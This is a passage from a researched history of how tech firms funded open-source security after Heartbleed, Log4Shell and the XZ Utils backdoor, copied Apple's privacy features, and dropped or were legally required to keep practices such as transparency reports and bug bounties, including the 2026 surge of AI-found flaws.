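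OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue calculated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time for a codebase of more than half a million lines. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, wrote in *economics of free software* (2014) that its foundation also sold support contracts and consulting, but had never taken in more than $1 million in a year. Those customers paid for specific work, which seldom included general maintenance.

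Economists call this the free-rider problem. Suppose that maintaining a library properly costs $1 million a year and saves each of 20 companies $200,000. Together they would save $4 million, but a company that paid for the maintenance alone would lose $800,000. If 12 of them split the bill, each pays about $83,000 and gains about $117,000 net. Any one of the 12 would gain more by dropping out, as long as the others kept paying.

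### Heartbleed and the Core Infrastructure Initiative

The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL became public on 7 April 2014. An attacker could ask a server to send back more data than the attacker had sent, and the server would fill the gap with up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which could include passwords and private keys. Walden cites an estimate that between 24 and 55 percent of popular HTTPS sites were vulnerable.

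The first money came from individuals, who made about 200 small donations. eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent the Next Heartbleed?* put the total at $9,000. Marquess thought this was nowhere near enough and wanted money from the companies and governments that used OpenSSL heavily and took it for granted.

On 24 April, 17 days after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced a joint fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* (2014) names twelve founding backers: Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Dell, Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NetApp, Rackspace and VMware. Five more companies, including Adobe and Huawei, had joined by 29 May. The next day, Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding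 Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) reported that funding had reached $5.4 million.

The twelve companies joined on the same day, so none of them went first. A joint announcement suits shared funding because each company can see that its rivals are paying too. Google also protected itself by making BoringSSL, its own version of OpenSSL, for Android and Chrome.

According to the Linux Foundation (2014), the first projects to receive money were OpenSSL; OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers; and the Network Time Protocol, which synchronizes computers' clocks. In June 2015 the initiative added nearly $500,000 for three more projects.

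### What improved in OpenSSL

The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, and donations paid for two more. By December 2014 the project had fifteen members. They spent the first ten months mostly on recruiting, planning and writing policies, and began large changes to the code in February 2015.

Walden measured the change in OpenSSL by fitting one line to its monthly figures before Heartbleed and another to those after, then estimating the jump between them. Code changes rose from about 46 a month to about 169. People found 91 security flaws in OpenSSL from 2014 to 2016, compared with 64 in all the years before. Only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed, so the higher count meant more people were looking for flaws, which was a sign of improvement. Automated tests increased from 42 to 152 by 2019. From 2017, two people had to approve every change.

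Most of these gains lasted. Between 2017 and 2019 people reported about seven flaws a year, the same rate as in the four years before Heartbleed, but the flaws were less severe.

The improvement cannot all be credited to the funding, because it arrived along with a great deal of attention. OpenSSL had 51 contributors before Heartbleed and 554 in the years after, though 331 of those made only one change. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that feeds random input to programs until they fail, found nine of the 16 flaws whose reports include the method of discovery. The paid audit, which the initiative announced in May 2014, did not take place until 2016, and the auditors are credited with finding just one published flaw.

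The initiative's own history is harder to trace. Its early announcements list members and grants but not a running total of spending. A different organisation, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, carried out the next audit of OpenSSL, published in 2019. In August 2020 the Linux Foundation moved the initiative's work into a new body, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). ACM Queue had warned in 2014 that funding OpenSSL would not be enough, because many other projects were in a similar state.

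### Log4Shell: $30 million in pledges

One of them was Log4j, a volunteer-maintained tool that Java programs use to record events. In December 2021 a flaw called Log4Shell became public. It let an attacker take over a server by getting the server to record a specially written line of text.

The White House held a meeting on open-source security on 13 January 2022. The next month, Google and Microsoft put $5 million into Alpha-Omega, a new OpenSSF fund (Alpha-Omega, *Reports*). A second meeting, on 12 May, brought together government officials and over 90 executives from 37 companies. OpenSSF presented a ten-point plan there, along with initial pledges of more than $30 million (Linux Foundation, 2022). The plan had a funding goal of $150 million and included outside reviews of up to 200 of the most important components every year.

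OpenSSF never came close to its $150 million goal. In TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023), Brian Behlendorf, who ran OpenSSF, described that figure as a first sketch of what might be possible. He also said that the $30 million had not been cash, and that the companies had asked OpenSSF to propose projects and prove their worth first.

The clearest record of spending is Alpha-Omega's. It raised $7.5 million in 2022 and gave out about $2 million that year. OpenSSF's *Alpha-Omega 2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists another ten grants worth over $2.8 million in 2023. The two-year total of about $4.8 million was 16 percent of the pledges and 3 percent of the goal. This understates what the companies gave, because it excludes the staff and services they had also pledged. But a promise of staff is easy to withdraw quietly. Aeva Black, who led open-source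 work at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told Cybersecurity Dive that several of the companies began moving these developers to AI tools after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Black said the commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised". Microsoft did not dispute this account but said it was still deeply involved, and Google said it continued to invest substantially. Amazon says it now spends more than it did just after Log4Shell.

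Free riding also continued. Executives from 37 companies attended the May meeting, but by the end of 2023 Alpha-Omega had only three continuing funders, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser, said that many companies had committed nothing because they did not recognise how much they gained from open-source code.

The money that did arrive went mostly to organisations behind widely used programming languages and tools, such as the Python Software Foundation, to hire security staff. This was probably a better use of a small sum than 200 audits, since a safer package repository protects every project that distributes code through it. But much of the remaining risk came from users who kept installing vulnerable software. Nearly four years after Log4Shell, 13 percent of Log4j downloads were still of the flawed version.

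### XZ Utils: an attacker who offered to help

XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression tools found on most Linux systems. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigating slow logins discovered that someone had hidden a backdoor in its latest versions, which had not yet reached most systems. The attacker had contributed to the project for about two years, winning the trust of an overworked maintainer and gaining the authority to publish releases.

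A single audit would probably not have prevented the XZ Utils backdoor, because an auditor reviews the code on a given date and the attacker could have waited until the review was over. XZ Utils lacked a second trusted person with time to check each change. OpenSSL had required that check since 2017, and it could enforce the rule because it had grown from two main developers to fifteen members. Funding for its developers therefore gave OpenSSL a protection that the audit could not have provided.

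No new industry fund seems to have followed the XZ Utils backdoor. In August 2024 the US government pledged $11 million for open-source security, but Black said it was not keeping that promise. Cable credits the response to the backdoor to CISA's earlier work connecting agencies with open-source developers, which meant people knew whom to call.

### 2026: too many flaws to fix

After Heartbleed the difficulty was finding flaws, but by 2026 AI systems could find them faster than volunteers could repair them. At first many reports were worthless, which led the data-transfer tool cURL to end its paid bounty in January 2026. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) dates a change to that spring, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, OpenAI began similar programmes, and reports were now often correct. OpenSSL's security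 inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said that its private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

By one comparison, Microsoft's monthly updates fixed 79 flaws in March and 966 in September. Slashdot's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record* (2026) repeats the September figure from BleepingComputer, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes* (2026) gives 974.

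The March count of 79 is harder to confirm, but running totals for the year suggest it is plausible. Infosecurity Magazine's counts for April to September add up to 2,428. TechRadar's *Microsoft September 2026 Patch Tuesday fixes nearly a thousand flaws* (2026) gives a total of 2,760 for the year so far, which leaves about 111 a month for January to March. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes* (2026) gives a lower total, just over 2,600, which leaves about 57 a month.

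Comparing September with one quiet month slightly exaggerates the rise. Microsoft fixed 1,139 flaws in 2025, or about 95 a month, so September's total was roughly ten times the monthly average, compared with twelve times the quiet month's total. The increase lasted beyond September, as Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports more than 1,400 fixes in October and 1,093 in November. Microsoft says AI helped find the flaws.

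Few of these flaws lead to attacks. By November 2026, about 95,000 flaws had been catalogued that year across all vendors, and only 217 of them were on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Someone still has to read each report to learn whether its flaw is one of those few. Microsoft can hire people to do that, but a volunteer project usually can't.

On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, to be managed by Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. GitHub added $5.5 million in cloud credits and funding through its own scheme, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source 'AI slop' reports*, and Google offered its AI tools for finding and repairing flaws. Some of the donors sell the systems that produce the reports, so they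 are paying part of a cost they helped create. The sum is also small for the task. Alpha-Omega once hoped to scan the 10,000 most important open-source projects, and $12.5 million shared equally among them would be $1,250 each, less than OpenSSL received in donations before Heartbleed. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem.

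Other offers provide labour. Since May, Alpha-Omega has paid for security engineers to work inside open-source communities, where they check reports and help write fixes. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, removes duplicate reports and sends the rest to maintainers in batches. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) says Athena had processed over 20,000 findings by June and written more than 2,000 patches. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This kind of help suits the new problem better than money for audits, which would produce more reports for maintainers to handle.

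### Which crises produced money

An earlier flaw in the same library is a useful test case. In 2006 Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, accidentally broke the random number generator in its copy of OpenSSL, which then produced easily guessed encryption keys until someone noticed in 2008. The table compares that episode with the later ones.

| Crisis | Days to first joint corporate pledge | Pledged | Spent | Three years later |
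|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's OpenSSL error (May 2008) | No fund | – | – | OpenSSL still typically received about $2,000 a year in donations |
| Heartbleed (April 2014) | 17 | $5.4 million by the end of May 2014 | Total unclear; nearly $500,000 committed to three projects in June 2015 | OpenSSL had more developers and stricter review |
| Log4Shell (December 2021) | About 55 to 80 | Over $30 million, partly in staff and services | $4.8 million in Alpha-Omega grants in 2022 and 2023; the rest unclear | Fund still active, but companies had moved staff to AI |
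| XZ Utils (March 2024) | No new fund | – | – | Due in March 2027 |
| Flaws found by AI (spring 2026) | Pledge came first, in March | $12.5 million, plus $5.5 million from GitHub | Too early to tell | Due in 2029 |

The Debian error was serious, but it affected only Debian and the systems built on it, so other companies could regard it as one distributor's mistake. Heartbleed and Log4Shell exposed many large companies at once. The XZ Utils backdoor could have done the same, but an engineer caught it in time. In these cases, companies created a joint fund when they had been in danger themselves, not merely when a project needed help. Five episodes cannot establish a rule, and XZ Utils may have needed no new fund because by 2024 companies could already give to an existing foundation.

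The 2026 pledge does not fit the pattern, since the donors paid before genuine findings arrived in large numbers. They were unusually well placed to foresee them because several of the donors were building the systems that would find the flaws.

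## 2014–2026: Apple's privacy branding and its rivals' responses

Paying for open-source security sells few products because customers rarely notice it. Apple chose protections that its customers could understand and made them a reason to buy an iPhone. It earns most of its revenue from devices, about half from the iPhone alone, while Google and Facebook earned most of theirs from advertising targeted with users' data. In September 2014 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, wrote to customers that users of a free online service are the product. In 2019 Apple put up a billboard in Las Vegas during a technology fair, promising that what happens on an iPhone stays there.

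The message cost Apple little to keep, and rivals could match it only by spending money or giving up data.

| Apple's move | Rival's response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Default iPhone encryption, September 2014 | Google promised the same for Android, then required it on fast new phones in October 2015 and on all new phones from September 2019 | One day for the promise, 13 months and five years for the rules |
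| App Store privacy labels, December 2020 | Google's Data safety section, April 2022 | 16 months |
| App Tracking Transparency, April 2021 | Google announced a replacement for Android's advertising identifier in February 2022 and gave it up in 2025 | No equivalent |
| Private Cloud Compute, June 2024 | Meta in April 2025, Google in November 2025 | 10 and 17 months |

### Encrypted phones

On 17 September 2014 Apple publicized a change in iOS 8, its new phone software. According to MTLR's *New iOS and Android Encryption Protections Spark Privacy Debate*, iOS 8 encrypted the phone's data with the user's passcode, which Apple could not bypass. Apple said it could therefore no longer extract that data for a government with a warrant.

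The change protected data on the phone but not the copies that many people kept on Apple's servers. It would not have stopped the thieves who had recently stolen nude photos of celebrities from iCloud accounts. IndustryWeek's *Google to Boost Android Encryption, Joining Apple* lists that theft and the surveillance revelations among the events that had shaken users' trust.

A day later, Google told the Washington Post that the next version of Android would also encrypt data by default. A Google spokesperson said in eWEEK's *New Android L OS to Encrypt Data to Reduce Hacking, Snooping* that Android had offered optional encryption for more than three years. Google may have hurried its announcement because of Apple, but it had done most of the engineering long before. MacDailyNews (2014), an Apple news site, mocked the promise and predicted that default encryption would take several years to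 reach users.

That turned out to be right. Google's own Nexus 6 and Nexus 9 came encrypted, but other makers' new devices often did not. TNW named the second Moto E and demonstration models of Samsung's Galaxy S6 as examples. 9to5Google reported that by January 2015, Google's rules for manufacturers "very strongly" recommended default encryption but did not require it. Google blamed performance problems, and TechSpot noted that encryption could slow a device's storage by more than 80 percent.

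Apple designed both the phone and its software, and had built encryption hardware into iPhones for years. Google depended on dozens of manufacturers, some of which used cheap chips without such hardware. In October 2015 Google began requiring default encryption, but only on new phones that were fast enough. Android 10 ended that exemption in September 2019, after Google's engineers developed a faster encryption method for cheap chips. The rule still covered only new models, so older unencrypted phones stayed in use.

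### Labels that developers fill in themselves

In December 2020 Apple began requiring every new or updated app to carry a privacy label in the App Store. The label lists the kinds of data the app collects and shows whether the developer links them to the user's identity or uses them for tracking. Because Apple controls the App Store, it could impose the labels on other companies' apps. Google announced its own version five months later and launched it in April 2022, giving developers until July to comply.

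Both companies let developers describe their own apps. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared two versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from the British App Store, one from before iOS 14 and one updated under the new rules. About a fifth of the apps were labeled as collecting no data, but 80 percent of these contained at least one tracking library, a piece of outside code that can report on users. A library may go unused, so its presence alone does not prove that a label is false, but about two-thirds of the "no data" apps contacted a known tracking company as soon as they were first opened.

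In 2023 Mozilla compared Google's labels with the privacy policies of 40 popular apps and found discrepancies in nearly 80 percent of them. Google objected that a company's policy covers all its products, while a label covers only one app. This criticism is fair, since a policy can mention data that the app never handles. Kollnig and colleagues avoided the problem by examining what the apps did.

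Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, the labels invite decoupling, because firms assess themselves and most users have no means of checking.

### Asking permission to track

Until April 2021, every iPhone gave apps an advertising identifier, a random number that let companies recognise the same person in different apps. Users could switch it off in the settings, but few did. With iOS 14.5, Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, a rule that apps had to ask users for permission first, and it withheld the identifier if they refused.

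Estimates of how many people agreed to tracking vary widely. About a year after the launch, the analytics company Flurry put the share at around a quarter, while AppsFlyer, which measures app advertising, reported over 40 percent. The two firms measured different apps, and the share also depends on whether it is calculated from all users or only those whom an app asked. By either estimate, most people refused, though most of them had left tracking on when refusing meant finding a setting.

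Kollnig and colleagues confirmed that the rule stopped apps from getting the identifier without consent. But apps contained about as many tracking libraries as before, and many still collected details such as the phone's model and language, which companies can combine into a "fingerprint" of the device. Nine apps broke Apple's rules by using code from a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba to compute a shared identifier in this way. Even so, tracking individuals had become harder, especially for small data brokers.

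Facebook bought full-page newspaper advertisements against Apple's plan in December 2020, saying it would hurt small businesses. In February 2022 its parent company, Meta, estimated that the change would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion, or 8 percent of its 2021 revenue. Meta had reason to make the damage look large to regulators and to blame Apple for its troubles. Its revenue did fall slightly in 2022, but TikTok was also taking some of its users' time and the advertising market was weak. Revenue grew 16 percent in 2023.

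Apple's rule also hurt advertisers. In a large experiment by economists from Meta, Northwestern University and the University of Chicago, the median cost of winning a new customer rose by roughly a third when Meta chose an advertisement's audience without data from other companies' apps and websites. This probably overstates the effect of Apple's rule, because Meta could still use such data about Android users and people who had agreed to tracking.

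Google never asked Android users a comparable question. They can delete their advertising identifier, but they have to look for the setting. In a longer-running plan, Google promised in January 2020 to remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years. These cookies let an advertising company recognise the same browser on many websites. Google cannot have been copying App Tracking Transparency, which Apple had not yet announced, but Apple's Safari browser had been restricting such cookies since 2017 and blocked them all by default from March 2020.

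Google postponed removing third-party cookies from Chrome three times and abandoned the plan in July 2024. One obstacle was the British competition authority, which feared that the removal would strengthen Google's own advertising business. Google also had reason to hesitate because a large part of its business places advertisements on other companies' sites. It had matched Apple on encryption and privacy labels, which cost it little advertising revenue.

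### What outsiders can check in Private Cloud Compute

Phones cannot run the largest AI models, so a phone has to send some requests to a server, which must read them to answer. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 as a way to do this without keeping the data or letting Apple's staff see it. Roughly, it works as follows:

1. Apple publishes the software that its servers run and records each version in an add-only public log, as issuers do with certificates.
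2. A server's hardware signs a statement identifying the software it has started, a step called attestation.
3. The user's device compares the statement with the log and encrypts the request only for servers that match.
4. A relay run by another company passes the request on, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
5. The server answers and is supposed to delete the request.

Anyone can examine the software Apple publishes for Private Cloud Compute. In October 2024 Apple released a research environment that lets people run and modify the server software on a Mac, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). Apple also offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws in the system. Its general bug bounty program had opened to everyone only in 2019.

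In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested the system without Apple's help by altering the tokens that an iPhone or Mac uses to prove it may send requests. The devices used the protocol Apple had described, and the answers did not depend on earlier requests, which is consistent with the servers keeping nothing. But the researchers could use a "one-time" token between two and five times. The live servers also skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source code.

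Neither flaw exposed anyone's messages. The missing check matters more as evidence of how hard the software is to verify. Apple has published only part of the source code, and outsiders cannot compile it to confirm that it produces exactly the software Apple ships. They have to study the finished program, which is much slower.

Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, so that AI could summarise messages that end-to-end encryption keeps from Meta's servers. Meta (2025) lists "enforceable guarantees", "non-targetability" and "verifiable transparency" among its requirements, and Apple's list includes all three. Non-targetability means that an attacker cannot single out one user without attacking the whole system. These shared terms are better evidence that Meta imitated Apple than the ten-month gap between their announcements.

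Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them severe. For example, the server loaded some settings after its hardware had recorded which software was running. An insider could have used those settings to add malicious code, and users' phones would still have trusted the server. Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues, including this one, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones. Outsiders also could not rebuild the server software, which Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rated as a severe problem. Meta had only partly solved it by 2026.

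The relay in Meta's design was meant to hide users' internet addresses from the company. In the October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), requests for some features can go directly to the chosen server, which may reveal users' addresses to Meta. Meta says it still prevents targeting by choosing servers at random.

Google's Private AI Compute followed in November 2025, first for features on its Pixel 10 phones. MacRumors' *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025) called it extremely similar to Apple's system. However, outsiders could check much less of Google's system than of Apple's.

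| | Apple | Meta | Google, at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server software | Anyone can download it | Researchers whom Meta accepts can inspect it | Google publishes digital fingerprints of it |
| How the phone recognises a genuine server | It checks the server's signed statement against a public log | It checks the statement against a log kept by Cloudflare | It checks for a key that Google's internal systems give only to approved servers |
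| Main gap | Part of the source code is secret | Models and their standing instructions are secret | Outside inspection of the servers' statements was only planned |

A fingerprint shows whether a program has changed, but not what it does. Google did let NCC Group, a security firm, review parts of the system for 100 working days. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that "Google, as a whole organization" could still decide to expose their data. They considered this risk unavoidable because the model must work on readable data and Google builds the chips.

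In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute beyond its own servers to the data centres of Google, a rival that had copied the design seven months earlier. The servers there use chips from Nvidia and Intel. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that at least two independent suppliers must vouch for any component that could leak user data, so that no single supplier could fake the check. Apple still approves all the software and has promised to publish it, but it began the service before all the protections were in place.

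### Critics and Apple's replies

App Tracking Transparency restricts companies that combine data from different firms' apps. Apple can target advertisements in its App Store using its own customers' activity there, so the rule does not apply to it. Kollnig and colleagues therefore warned that the rule strengthens large companies that already have plenty of their own data. Apple responds that it follows the same rule as everyone else and asks users separately before personalising advertisements.

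In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the permission request. It accepted the request's purpose but found that Apple had designed it unfairly. App publishers often had to show a second request to comply with European data law, and a user had to agree twice but refuse only once. Italy's competition authority fined Apple about €98 million that December. Apple disputed both decisions and had warned that pressure in Europe might force it to withdraw the feature there.

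Apple also profits from the advertising it criticises. Google paid it about $20 billion in 2022 to remain the default search engine in Safari. Meta's finance chief suggested that these payments gave Apple a reason to restrict web browsers less than apps. He had an obvious grievance, but Apple's interest in selling devices does not alone explain every choice it made.

Apple's claim to protect privacy on principle is harder to defend in China. In 2017 it removed apps there that let people get around the state's internet controls. In 2018 it moved Chinese customers' iCloud data to a state-owned company's data centres and stored the encryption keys in China too. Apple says that it must obey local law, controls the keys and has never compromised its users' security there, but outsiders cannot check the last two claims. When the British government demanded access to encrypted iCloud data in 2025,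 Apple withdrew its strongest protection from British users, so they at least knew they had lost it.

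## 2019–2026: practices that lapsed or became law

Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud protection from British users after offering it to them for about two years. The Bass model cannot represent such a reversal because it counts every firm that adopts a practice as a permanent adopter. Companies have deleted transparency reports, stopped paying for reports of security flaws, and removed encryption. Over the same years, European and American authorities made some of the voluntary practices compulsory, usually in an altered form.

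### Encryption that users had to switch on

Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most of what a user keeps in iCloud, including backups and photos, so that Apple can no longer hand it over. In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to this data under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which bars companies from revealing that they have received such an order. In February Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said that existing users would have to turn it off.

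The order reportedly covered users outside Britain, and American officials objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported a second order, limited to British users' data, and Apple still did not offer the feature in Britain. American pressure seems to have helped Americans but not British users.

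Meta was under no such order when it removed encrypted chats from Instagram in May 2026, but both withdrawn features were optional. No large messaging service that encrypts by default, such as WhatsApp, iMessage or Messenger, has stopped doing so. Removing an option affects only the people who chose it, and the company can justify the removal by saying that few people used it, as Meta did. Defaults might also last because the companies that set them cared more about encryption, but that cannot explain why Meta dropped the option on Instagram and kept the default on Messenger.

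### Transparency reports that stopped or disappeared

By 2019, at least 11 of the 70 companies that had ever published a transparency report had missed a year, according to Access Now's *Going dark*. The exact number is unclear because *Going dark* contradicts itself. It says that only 12 of the 70 had published every year since their first report, which would mean 58 had missed a year, but also that only 11 (15.71 percent) had missed one. The first figure better fits Access Now's complaint about stagnation. Medium and DreamHost had each published a single report in five years. Access Now concluded that governments should require companies to report.

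In September 2024, X, formerly Twitter, published a new transparency report and removed all its earlier ones, according to Access Now's *Ten years of tracking transparency* (2025). Even companies that stop reporting usually leave their old figures online. Twitter had been one of the first companies to follow Google in publishing these reports, so the removal took more than a decade of figures off the site. Some survive in news stories and web archives, but readers can no longer easily compare the demands Twitter received before and after Elon Musk bought it in 2022.

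X ranked first in Ranking Digital Rights' 2022 index of large platforms but fell to seventh in the next edition. *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech* (Ranking Digital Rights, 2025) calls this the most dramatic drop in the index's history. X's score fell by 14.62 points (Ranking Digital Rights, *Score changes since 2022*, 2025). X had suspended its transparency reports in 2022 and 2023 and stopped describing who in the company oversees human rights. The score may be slightly too harsh, because X published a new transparency report a month after the index's cut-off date.

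Unlike X, ten of the 13 companies in both editions improved. But for the third time in a row no company scored above 50 percent, and Microsoft led with the same 50 percent as in 2022. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent made the most progress, which Ranking Digital Rights attributes to a Chinese government crackdown on the industry and to pressure from foreign investors. They disclosed more about their governance but still published nothing about government demands for user data, which the government has little reason to ask them to disclose.

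The phone companies' results were similarly mixed. In June 2026, Ranking Digital Rights (2026) found that nine of 12 had improved since 2022. Telefónica ranked first with 57 percent, and MTN rose from sixth to second. But as a group, the companies were less open about network shutdowns and censorship demands than in 2022. A company can raise its total score by publishing more policies while disclosing less about the subjects most sensitive to governments.

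Companies may also find it easier to stop publishing transparency reports because fewer people would notice. A 2024 study by Reid, Pendleton and Czabovsky, *Social media transparency reports*, found that both the reports and news coverage of them were declining. The two declines probably reinforce each other, since journalists have less to write about when companies publish less.

### Bounties and the flood of AI-written reports

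Bug bounties, by contrast, lapsed because too many people responded to them. Daniel Stenberg, who founded cURL, opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, with money from the Internet Bug Bounty. For years, more than 15 percent of the reports described a real flaw. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent, as people sent in plausible reports of flaws that language models had invented. Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to send such reports.

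He suspected that the money was a large part of the problem. But according to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node.js and Rails, received about as many reports as before or slightly fewer, so payment alone cannot explain why cURL received so many worthless ones.

Within weeks cURL had the opposite problem, a surge in reports of real flaws. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 percent described real flaws. For every 100 reports cURL received in 2025, fewer than five were real. In the same amount of time, it was now receiving about 200, of which about 31 were real. Someone also had to read the other 169, though more of them than before described ordinary bugs.

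Ending the bounty probably did not cause the improvement, because developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when someone asked what cURL had done differently.

Ending payments could discourage people from inventing flaws, but it did nothing about the growing number of real ones. cURL refused all flaw reports throughout July 2026. Stenberg thought this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, although he could not rule out that attackers had gained from it. The October release fixed 22 flaws, including the first high-severity one since 2023, which an Anthropic researcher had found with the company's scanner.

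Since 26 October cURL has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity, which make up over 90 percent of reports, in its public issue tracker. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to use them, but hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. For these flaws, cURL has replaced coordinated disclosure with something like the full disclosure of the 1990s, except that the maintainers themselves now ask for it because they can't keep up with the reports.

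The Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid cURL's rewards, stopped taking new reports on 27 March. It had run since 2012 and awarded more than $1.5 million, four-fifths of it for finding flaws and one-fifth for fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne, which runs the fund, said the balance between finding and fixing had shifted. Node.js also paused its bounty program for lack of funding, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. A shared fund can spread a practice to projects that could not afford it alone, but they may all lose it when the fund stops.

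Intel suspended its bug bounty program in September 2026 and replaced it with one that accepts reports but pays nothing. The old program offered up to $100,000 per flaw and accounted for 105 of the 231 flaws that Intel addressed in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*. Intel gave no reason for the change. Phoronix speculated in *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program* that it was connected to AI-written reports.

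When Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software on 1 October, it said that automated reports had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" were not valid (Markovic 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It had warned of the problem in March (Keverenge 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). Google still accepts reports about the supply chain of its open-source projects, and it pays for security improvements to them through a separate program. It has promised only an update on the pause by the end of March 2027, although a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* describes the pause as lasting until 2027.

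Google's complaint and Stenberg's statement in April that junk reports were no longer a problem can both be right. About 85 percent of reports to cURL still did not describe a confirmed vulnerability, so Google could have received equally good reports and truthfully said that most were invalid. Google has not published its own rate, so it is unclear how many of its reports described invented flaws and how many described real but harmless bugs.

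Bounties as a whole are not in decline. Google paid out a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, even after cutting some individual rewards, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, said in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that payouts to researchers rose 26 percent in the first half of the year, though she expects rewards for routine flaws to fall. HackerOne earns money from bounties, so its optimism should be discounted somewhat, but Google also expected its payouts to rise.

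Except for Intel's, these closures affected open-source code, where volunteers often check the reports and the bounty goes only to the finder. Intel and cURL stopped paying for reports but kept accepting them, which is the older of the two practices.

### What the new rules copied and what they changed

The EU's Digital Services Act made transparency reports compulsory. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most other online services since February 2024, with exemptions for small firms. Companies must report on their content moderation at least once a year, or twice a year for platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. The reports must cover government orders, complaints from users, and what the company removed under its own rules. Etsy and Twitter had begun voluntarily publishing figures on such removals in 2015 and 2016.

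The Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, which addresses the old complaint that nobody outside could check the figures. A common template, which companies have used to collect data since July 2025, should make their reports comparable. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. But the reports need to include only orders from EU member states, so companies can still choose whether to publish demands from the United States, India or any other country outside the EU, even though such demands were the reason for the first transparency reports.

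X shows the difference a legal duty can make. It had suspended its voluntary reports, but in November 2023 it published the one the Act required. It did not comply with every requirement, though, and in December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, partly for failing to give the public proper access to information about advertisements and to give researchers access to data.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does something similar for flaws in software and connected devices. From December 2027, manufacturers must have a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy, provide a contact address for reports, fix flaws without delay and publish details once a fix is available. These were all voluntary practices described in the 2014 ISO standard. The Act sets no fixed number of days for a fix, so finders such as Project Zero will still have to set their own deadlines.

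The Act's main novelty is that manufacturers must report to governments. This duty began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and covers flaws that attackers are already using. It works as follows:

1. Within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, the manufacturer sends an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification with what it knows about the flaw and any measures users can take.
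3. Within 14 days of having a fix or workaround, it sends a final report.

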